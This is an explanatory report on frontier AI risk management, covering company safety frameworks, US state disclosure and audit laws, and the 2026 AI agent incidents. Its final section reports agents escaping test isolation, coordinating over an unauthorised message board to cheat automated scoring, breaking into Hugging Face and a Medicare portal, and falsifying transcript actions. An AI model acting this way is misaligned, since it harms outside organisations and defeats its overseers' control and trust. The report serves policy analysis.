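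The starting point is a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as a probability and severity of harm over a given period. If severity is hard to quantify, a developer can put a probability on a described event, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit for AI too, through a democratic process. Until that happens, they say, developers should set their own, consult the public, and justify and document any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

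Developers then translate the tolerance into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the situation is, usually by what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value, or development stops.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, must protect it to "security level 3" on a scale of how hard a model is to steal. This protection is meant to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent.

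They do not show the calculation behind this pair, but invented figures can illustrate how it might work. In this example, the damage happens only if criminals steal the model and then use it successfully.

| Cybench score | Security level | Chance of theft per year | Chance that thieves cause $500 million in damage | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 2 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
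| 60% | 3 | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |

Level 2 is enough for the weaker model. For the stronger one, level 2 would leave the risk at four times the 1 per cent limit, so the developer has to move to level 3. If the limit were 0.5 per cent, even level 3 would fail, because the chance of theft would have to be 2.5 per cent or less. The developer's risk limit and the model's capability together determine the minimum level of control.

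Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget. In the last row, theft uses 0.8 of the 1 per cent, which leaves little for misuse by customers who don't steal the model. The developer would need a second pair to cover this misuse, perhaps with a limit on how often users get past the safeguards each month.

The estimates in the middle columns are the weak point. Campos and colleagues suggest asking expert panels questions such as which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of success by 10 percentage points. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance. Still, a critic who thinks 4 per cent is too optimistic for theft can dispute that number, which they couldn't do if the developer promised only "appropriate" security.

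For loss of control, there may be no suitable safeguard to measure. Once a model can cause serious harm by itself, the developer would need positive evidence that it will not. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

### Owners, boards and auditors

Campos and colleagues also want different people to make, challenge and check decisions. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for keeping it within the tolerance. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but owns no risk, so that release deadlines do not affect the advice. A committee of the board oversees senior management. Internal auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they examine, and outside auditors supply expertise the company lacks.

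In the cyber example, the owner would have to get the model to level 3. The chief risk officer might question the 4 per cent estimate, auditors would check whether the protection worked, and the board could refuse to accept the remaining risk. IRGC separates appraisal from management for much the same reason, although in this example everyone except the outside auditor belongs to the company.

Developers can do much of this work before the final training run, including setting tolerances and thresholds and forecasting which thresholds the model will reach. Starting early helps because security takes a long time to build, and the commercial pressure to compromise grows as a release approaches.

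### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used this proposal to assess the 12 published frameworks. They derived 65 weighted criteria from it and scored each company on all of them, producing 780 scores. A company gets 0 per cent if its framework does not mention a practice, 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

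| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
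| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all companies combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from banks, airlines and nuclear operators. In analysis and evaluation, the imaginary company reaches only 39 per cent, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

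The 54 per cent figure may overstate what a leading developer would find easy. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered leaders in model capabilities. Such a company may find strict promises easier to make because it is further from having to act on them.

On governance, ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on whether to proceed with a model. Far fewer gave anyone the job of challenging the decision. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive dedicated to this task, and only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management committee for risk. OpenAI scored well for its Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can decide without the group and can accept the remaining risks. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 per cent for board-level oversight.

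Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Outside audits were more common but often narrow. G42 promised one every year to verify compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures made the model safe enough. No company promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. The EU Code goes further by normally limiting how long a signatory can delay publication of independent findings.

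Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent for promising to tell the public about the risks they assess, and Google DeepMind scored 25 per cent. Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent for committing to share information with governments and other companies, but OpenAI scored 10 per cent because it did not specify what it would share. A company can therefore be fairly open with the public but vague about what it will share with governments, or the reverse.

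Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing on unknown risks in the companies' frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for processes to discover kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework included a team to look for new categories of risk, but the version Stelling and colleagues assessed did not. Campos and colleagues recommend tests in which experts explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. Such tests might reveal that a model with little knowledge of biology becomes dangerous once a user gives it long technical documents.

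Every company scored below 25 per cent on **risk tolerance**. Some described the harm they wanted to avoid. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI specified thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Almost every company also scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its tolerance, so the people who would be harmed had no recognised role in deciding how much risk to accept.

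Some companies compared their risk with that of competitors. Meta's framework, for example, applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under this approach, a model may count as adding little risk if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. Each release then makes the next easier to justify, even though the total risk keeps growing.

### Limits of the comparison

The scores measure published promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A company with careful staff could score lower than one that ignores its own framework, because its document is shorter. The scoring also does not assess the quality of a process, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold set far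 too high.

The benchmark is not independent either. SaferAI proposed it, and several people worked on both the proposal and the assessment. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. They publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism, but someone who rejects the benchmark would reach different totals. AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

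None of this undermines the more specific findings, such as whether a framework contains a numerical risk tolerance, which anyone can check by reading the framework. The overall percentages deserve less weight because they depend on how much each criterion counts.

### Promises that change

A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August 2025 version said only that xAI "may" give them access to certain information. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. By July, Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the August version omitted the specific thresholds.

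The third version of Google DeepMind's framework likewise replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating" it. This version also stopped naming the internal councils that review decisions. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 and did explain it. The first version of its policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together.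 The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had based important decisions on.

The new approach gives readers more information about risk but a weaker assurance about what Anthropic will do. Estimating risk across all models is better than judging each one alone, because small risks can add up. But Anthropic no longer promises to halt if a report finds a high risk. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it would have had that freedom without any policy.

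Later that month Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick a sympathetic one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year, so anyone relying on a particular commitment has to keep checking that it is still in the policy.

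### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could observe whether staff follow the company's safety framework, which comparing documents cannot show. Their value will depend on what they may see, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish unfavourable findings.

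On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

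- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The accord addresses some of the largest gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. Of the six signatories, three had scored zero on internal audit and none had scored above 25 per cent. But the accord does not set a maximum level of risk, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without assessing whether those controls are sufficient. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

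The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore commission very different audits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but without access to the findings they will know much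 less about whether the audit changed anything.

### Discretion and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want some discretion. They set thresholds for abilities no model has yet, using tests that may soon be obsolete. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve them. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Competition is another reason. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards.

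Some arguments for confidentiality are equally strong. A precise account of how a company guards its models would help someone trying to steal them. Anthropic (2026) omits intellectual property and details that could help attackers get past its protections from the public version of its safety roadmap. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version.

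Stelling and colleagues reply that the answer depends on a framework's purpose. If it mainly helps a company learn to manage unfamiliar risks, flexible wording is reasonable. If regulators and the public are meant to hold the company to it, they need commitments they can verify. Most of the 12 frameworks offered few of these. A company cannot fairly present its framework as assurance to the public while keeping the wording as flexible as it would be for an internal experiment.

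The need for secrecy also has limits. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on its security measures, including the encryption standards it uses, so Amazon evidently did not think this much detail would help an attacker. Amazon scored highest of the 12 companies on protection against theft, while xAI and Naver scored zero. Where publishing the evidence would be dangerous, an outside auditor with full access can check it and publish only a conclusion.

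Uncertainty is also a better reason to change a threshold than to leave it vague. A developer could publish a provisional limit, a date for reviewing it and the reasons for any change. It could also publish its reasons for departing from the framework in a particular case, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations. Competition is harder to address this way, because a company's safeguards are still weaker after it explains that it lowered them to match a rival.

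## US state laws on AI disclosure and audit

Three US states have passed laws that require large developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Developers still decide what commitments the framework contains. California enacted SB 53 (Senate Bill 53) in September 2025, New York completed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The three laws share a "core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and differ mainly in the following respects.

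| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
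| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

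GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's final text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading control.

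A large developer has to publish two kinds of document:

- A framework describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection against theft and the risks of using its own models internally. The company reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not have to do when they reworded their frameworks in 2025.
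- A transparency report comes out no later than each new model. It gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. Smaller frontier developers publish only the basic facts about the model.

The company can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In California, the company makes the first decision about what is confidential, whereas under EU law on GMOs an authority decides.

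Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office will give legislators and the governor an annual summary without company names.

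The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the resulting harm is large enough to be catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

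SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Employees without a safety role have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

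Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million if its documents are missing or misleading, or if it fails to report an incident or follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $15 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators then replaced it with a text close to California's law. They also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's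 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), has the same thresholds, publication duties and grounds for redaction as SB 53. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer can't wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. The Act has no whistleblower section.

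New York also creates a specialised regulatory office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting duties, such as requiring companies to submit their frameworks. Large developers pay its costs.

Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement that names its main owners and contact people. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act does not require evidence of safety in the statement or authorise the office to reject a dangerous model. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

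### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the duty as having "no analog in California or New York law". The details below come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

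The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency reports, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor's report must explain any material deviation, recommend better ways to ensure compliance, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises or take no copies.

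The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may also redact the copy it gives to officials, so the auditor can know more than the state does. By comparison, the EU's AI Office receives a signatory's complete framework.

### SB 813 and AB 1405: organising the auditors

An audit requirement is of little use without competent, independent auditors. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this subject on 9 September 2026.

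Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also decide how to suspend or remove them, for instance over a conflict of interest. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

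California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove them from the register. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer soon afterwards.

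Relying on a company for money and access also threatens an auditor's independence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. METR may have had no practical alternative, but a company that supplies the tools for an investigation can make the next one harder.

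The two states' laws fit together poorly. California is organising auditors but does not require AI developers to hire them. Illinois requires audits starting in the month California's criteria are due. Illinois could later recognise California's designations, but its Act does not require it to.

### The state checks the promise

SB 53 and its counterparts specify what a developer's framework must cover but not how much protection it must provide. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls for developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The laws define how severe a catastrophe must be to count but set no maximum probability, and a risk tolerance, as the term is used for company frameworks, needs both.

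The consequences are easiest to see with two invented developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | One week of in-house tests; release unless the model can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon | Four weeks of tests with outside biologists; no release if the model gives a novice useful help with any step |
| Conduct | Keeps the promise | Stops testing after two weeks because a rival is about to release a model |
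| Actual chance of a mass-casualty attack | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Legal result | No violation | A violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million |

Developer A's model is 100 times more dangerous than Developer B's, but only Developer B has broken the law. An Illinois auditor could find that Developer A had substantially complied, but would report a material deviation by Developer B and recommend ways to prevent another.

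B could also have avoided the penalty by first changing "four weeks" to "two weeks" in its framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. A lawyer could reasonably advise either company to use cautious wording, since a promise that the company "may" do something is almost impossible to break.

Enforcing B's promise is still useful, because customers and officials may have relied on it and could not otherwise discover that the tests had stopped early. A's framework is also public, so critics can point out its weakness, but neither they nor the Attorney General can make A change it.

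### Who is heard

Organised groups considerably influenced the legislation. The advocacy organisations Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Senate Rules Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law also adopts key elements of a report by an expert working group. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network (2026) wrote in support of both audit bills.

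The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators also responded to opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for audits from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. SB 813 became weaker too. An earlier version, which the committee also analysed, would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards.

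The public has a small role once the laws apply. Anyone can report a critical safety incident, but officials in all three states must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The laws don't require anyone to consult the public about a framework or invite comments before a model's release. New York and Illinois also state that their laws give individuals no right to sue over violations.

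SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, "as appropriate". None of these laws requires a concern assessment, so officials can learn what experts think of an audit method without finding out which risks Californians consider worth taking.

### Starting with disclosure

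California's legislators reasoned that compulsory reporting under SB 53 would give the government and the public better information. They noted that major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) argued that the law would build trust while allowing innovation to continue. Disclosure rules are also easier to correct than a badly chosen risk limit.

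Disclosure was also politically easier to require. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to prevent serious harm from AI models. Businesses have strongly resisted comprehensive state AI laws, and the federal government has discouraged them, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw SB 53 as a first step.

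The main objection to disclosure is that the company writes the evidence on which others judge it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to independent verification. Verification addresses the worry that a company's statements may be false, but does nothing when a company truthfully reports weak safeguards. Disclosure also works only if somebody with influence reads the documents and acts. Residents near a data centre, or patients in a hospital that an AI-assisted attack might disable, cannot respond as customers can by switching to another company.

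The case for disclosure is therefore strongest if legislators use what they learn to set minimum standards later. Officials in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to the law in their annual reports. In California, the only updates the Department of Technology has to recommend are to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

### Federal pre-emption

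Federal pre-emption means federal law overrides conflicting state law. President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws in December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, according to Alston & Bird. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an Act of Congress to stop a state from enforcing its law.

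Congress had not passed such an Act by September 2026. MLex (2026) reported that federal legislation was stalled, although Newsom and major AI companies wanted national standards. It expected other states to follow California's new audit laws in 2027. The White House accord creates no legal duties that could replace state duties.

Companies worry about having to follow different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork". The problem is still modest for the three frontier AI laws, since a developer could write one framework and report every incident within 72 hours. The problem would grow if states began to require different tests or set different risk limits.

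The state laws already allow for federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also required equivalent independent audits. Congress could override that condition with a national law that required only disclosure and barred states from requiring more. Such a law would end the Illinois audit requirement, possibly before the first audit takes place.

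## How disclosure worked in the 2026 AI agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human supervision. The companies were training or testing these agents and had not meant them to attack real targets. Once the companies discovered the break-ins, they had to decide whom to tell, when, and how much.

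The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report of 26 August and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Those for the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

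| Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the affected party | First publication | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach the AI company Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI followed on 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, but one organisation still not reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
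| An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics portal, 18 June (US date) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat the automated scoring.

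OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in the weeks before the breach:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

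The first two are missed warnings in IRGC's sense. Responders acted on the third, but they repaired the software without recognising that the agents were cooperating. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Responsibility was also unclear. OpenAI has since started to specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, isolate a system or have affected parties notified. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigation did not cover the company's remedies.

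### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

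OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. It updated its first public notice on 29 July and published the technical report four weeks later. Disclosure was quick once OpenAI knew what had happened, but Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic started on 23 July, found three incidents on Friday 24 July, and sent notices the following Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they might never have found out otherwise. The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to review its earlier training and tests, which is how it discovered the Medicare breach.

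Public disclosure worked here because other developers ran similar tests and could check their records for the same problem. A confidential report to a regulator would have had the same effect only if the regulator had warned those developers.

Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, left them connected. Anthropic acknowledged that both firms could have examined the records more thoroughly. In IRGC's terms, responsibility for checking the connection was unclear.

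It is also unclear who counts as an affected party. In one incident, harmful code from an Anthropic model ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic counts that company among the three affected organisations and also informed the public software registry that had carried the code. In its post, Anthropic does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

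### What outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, apart from the computing credits that a Californian senator's office later questioned. OpenAI gave them:

- about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning;
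- about 1.2 million entries from the main message board;
- conversations with nine of its researchers.

The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

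But the records were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified while practising ways to fool the scoring system. The investigators also had so much text to analyse that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and the team looked mostly at the last week. These dates excluded the warning in May, the alert on 19 July and the notice to Hugging Face. OpenAI's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards were also out of scope. The independent report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot establish whether OpenAI responded or disclosed quickly enough. To judge that, readers depend mainly on OpenAI's account, which Wijk and colleagues did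 not see before publication.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. As a safeguard, the investigators stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they said it had not. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after severe enough incidents.

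METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants broader access in future, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In July, Anthropic was discussing a METR review with access to all its transcripts and some access to the models, which would go further than OpenAI's arrangement. A month later, Anthropic was still planning that review.

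### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age dates the breach to early on 19 June, Australian time, 83 days before OpenAI's email arrived (84 by the US date). OpenAI's security team took up to 54 of those days to record the incident, and the email arrived at least 29 days after that. OpenAI took so long to notice the breach that even an immediate email would have come late.

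OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it a day and a half later during a routine check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI had known about the weakness for about a month before the agency did, and somebody else could have exploited it in that time.

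This is the clearest case of excluding an affected party. While only OpenAI knew about the breach, the agency could not protect its system or check for itself whether the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the breach minor.

Responsibility within the Australian government was unclear too. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the first notice to Albanese's office. Services Australia treated the breach as a low-impact technical problem and had not contacted the country's AI Safety Institute when a minister's office asked about it on 19 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week before the email.

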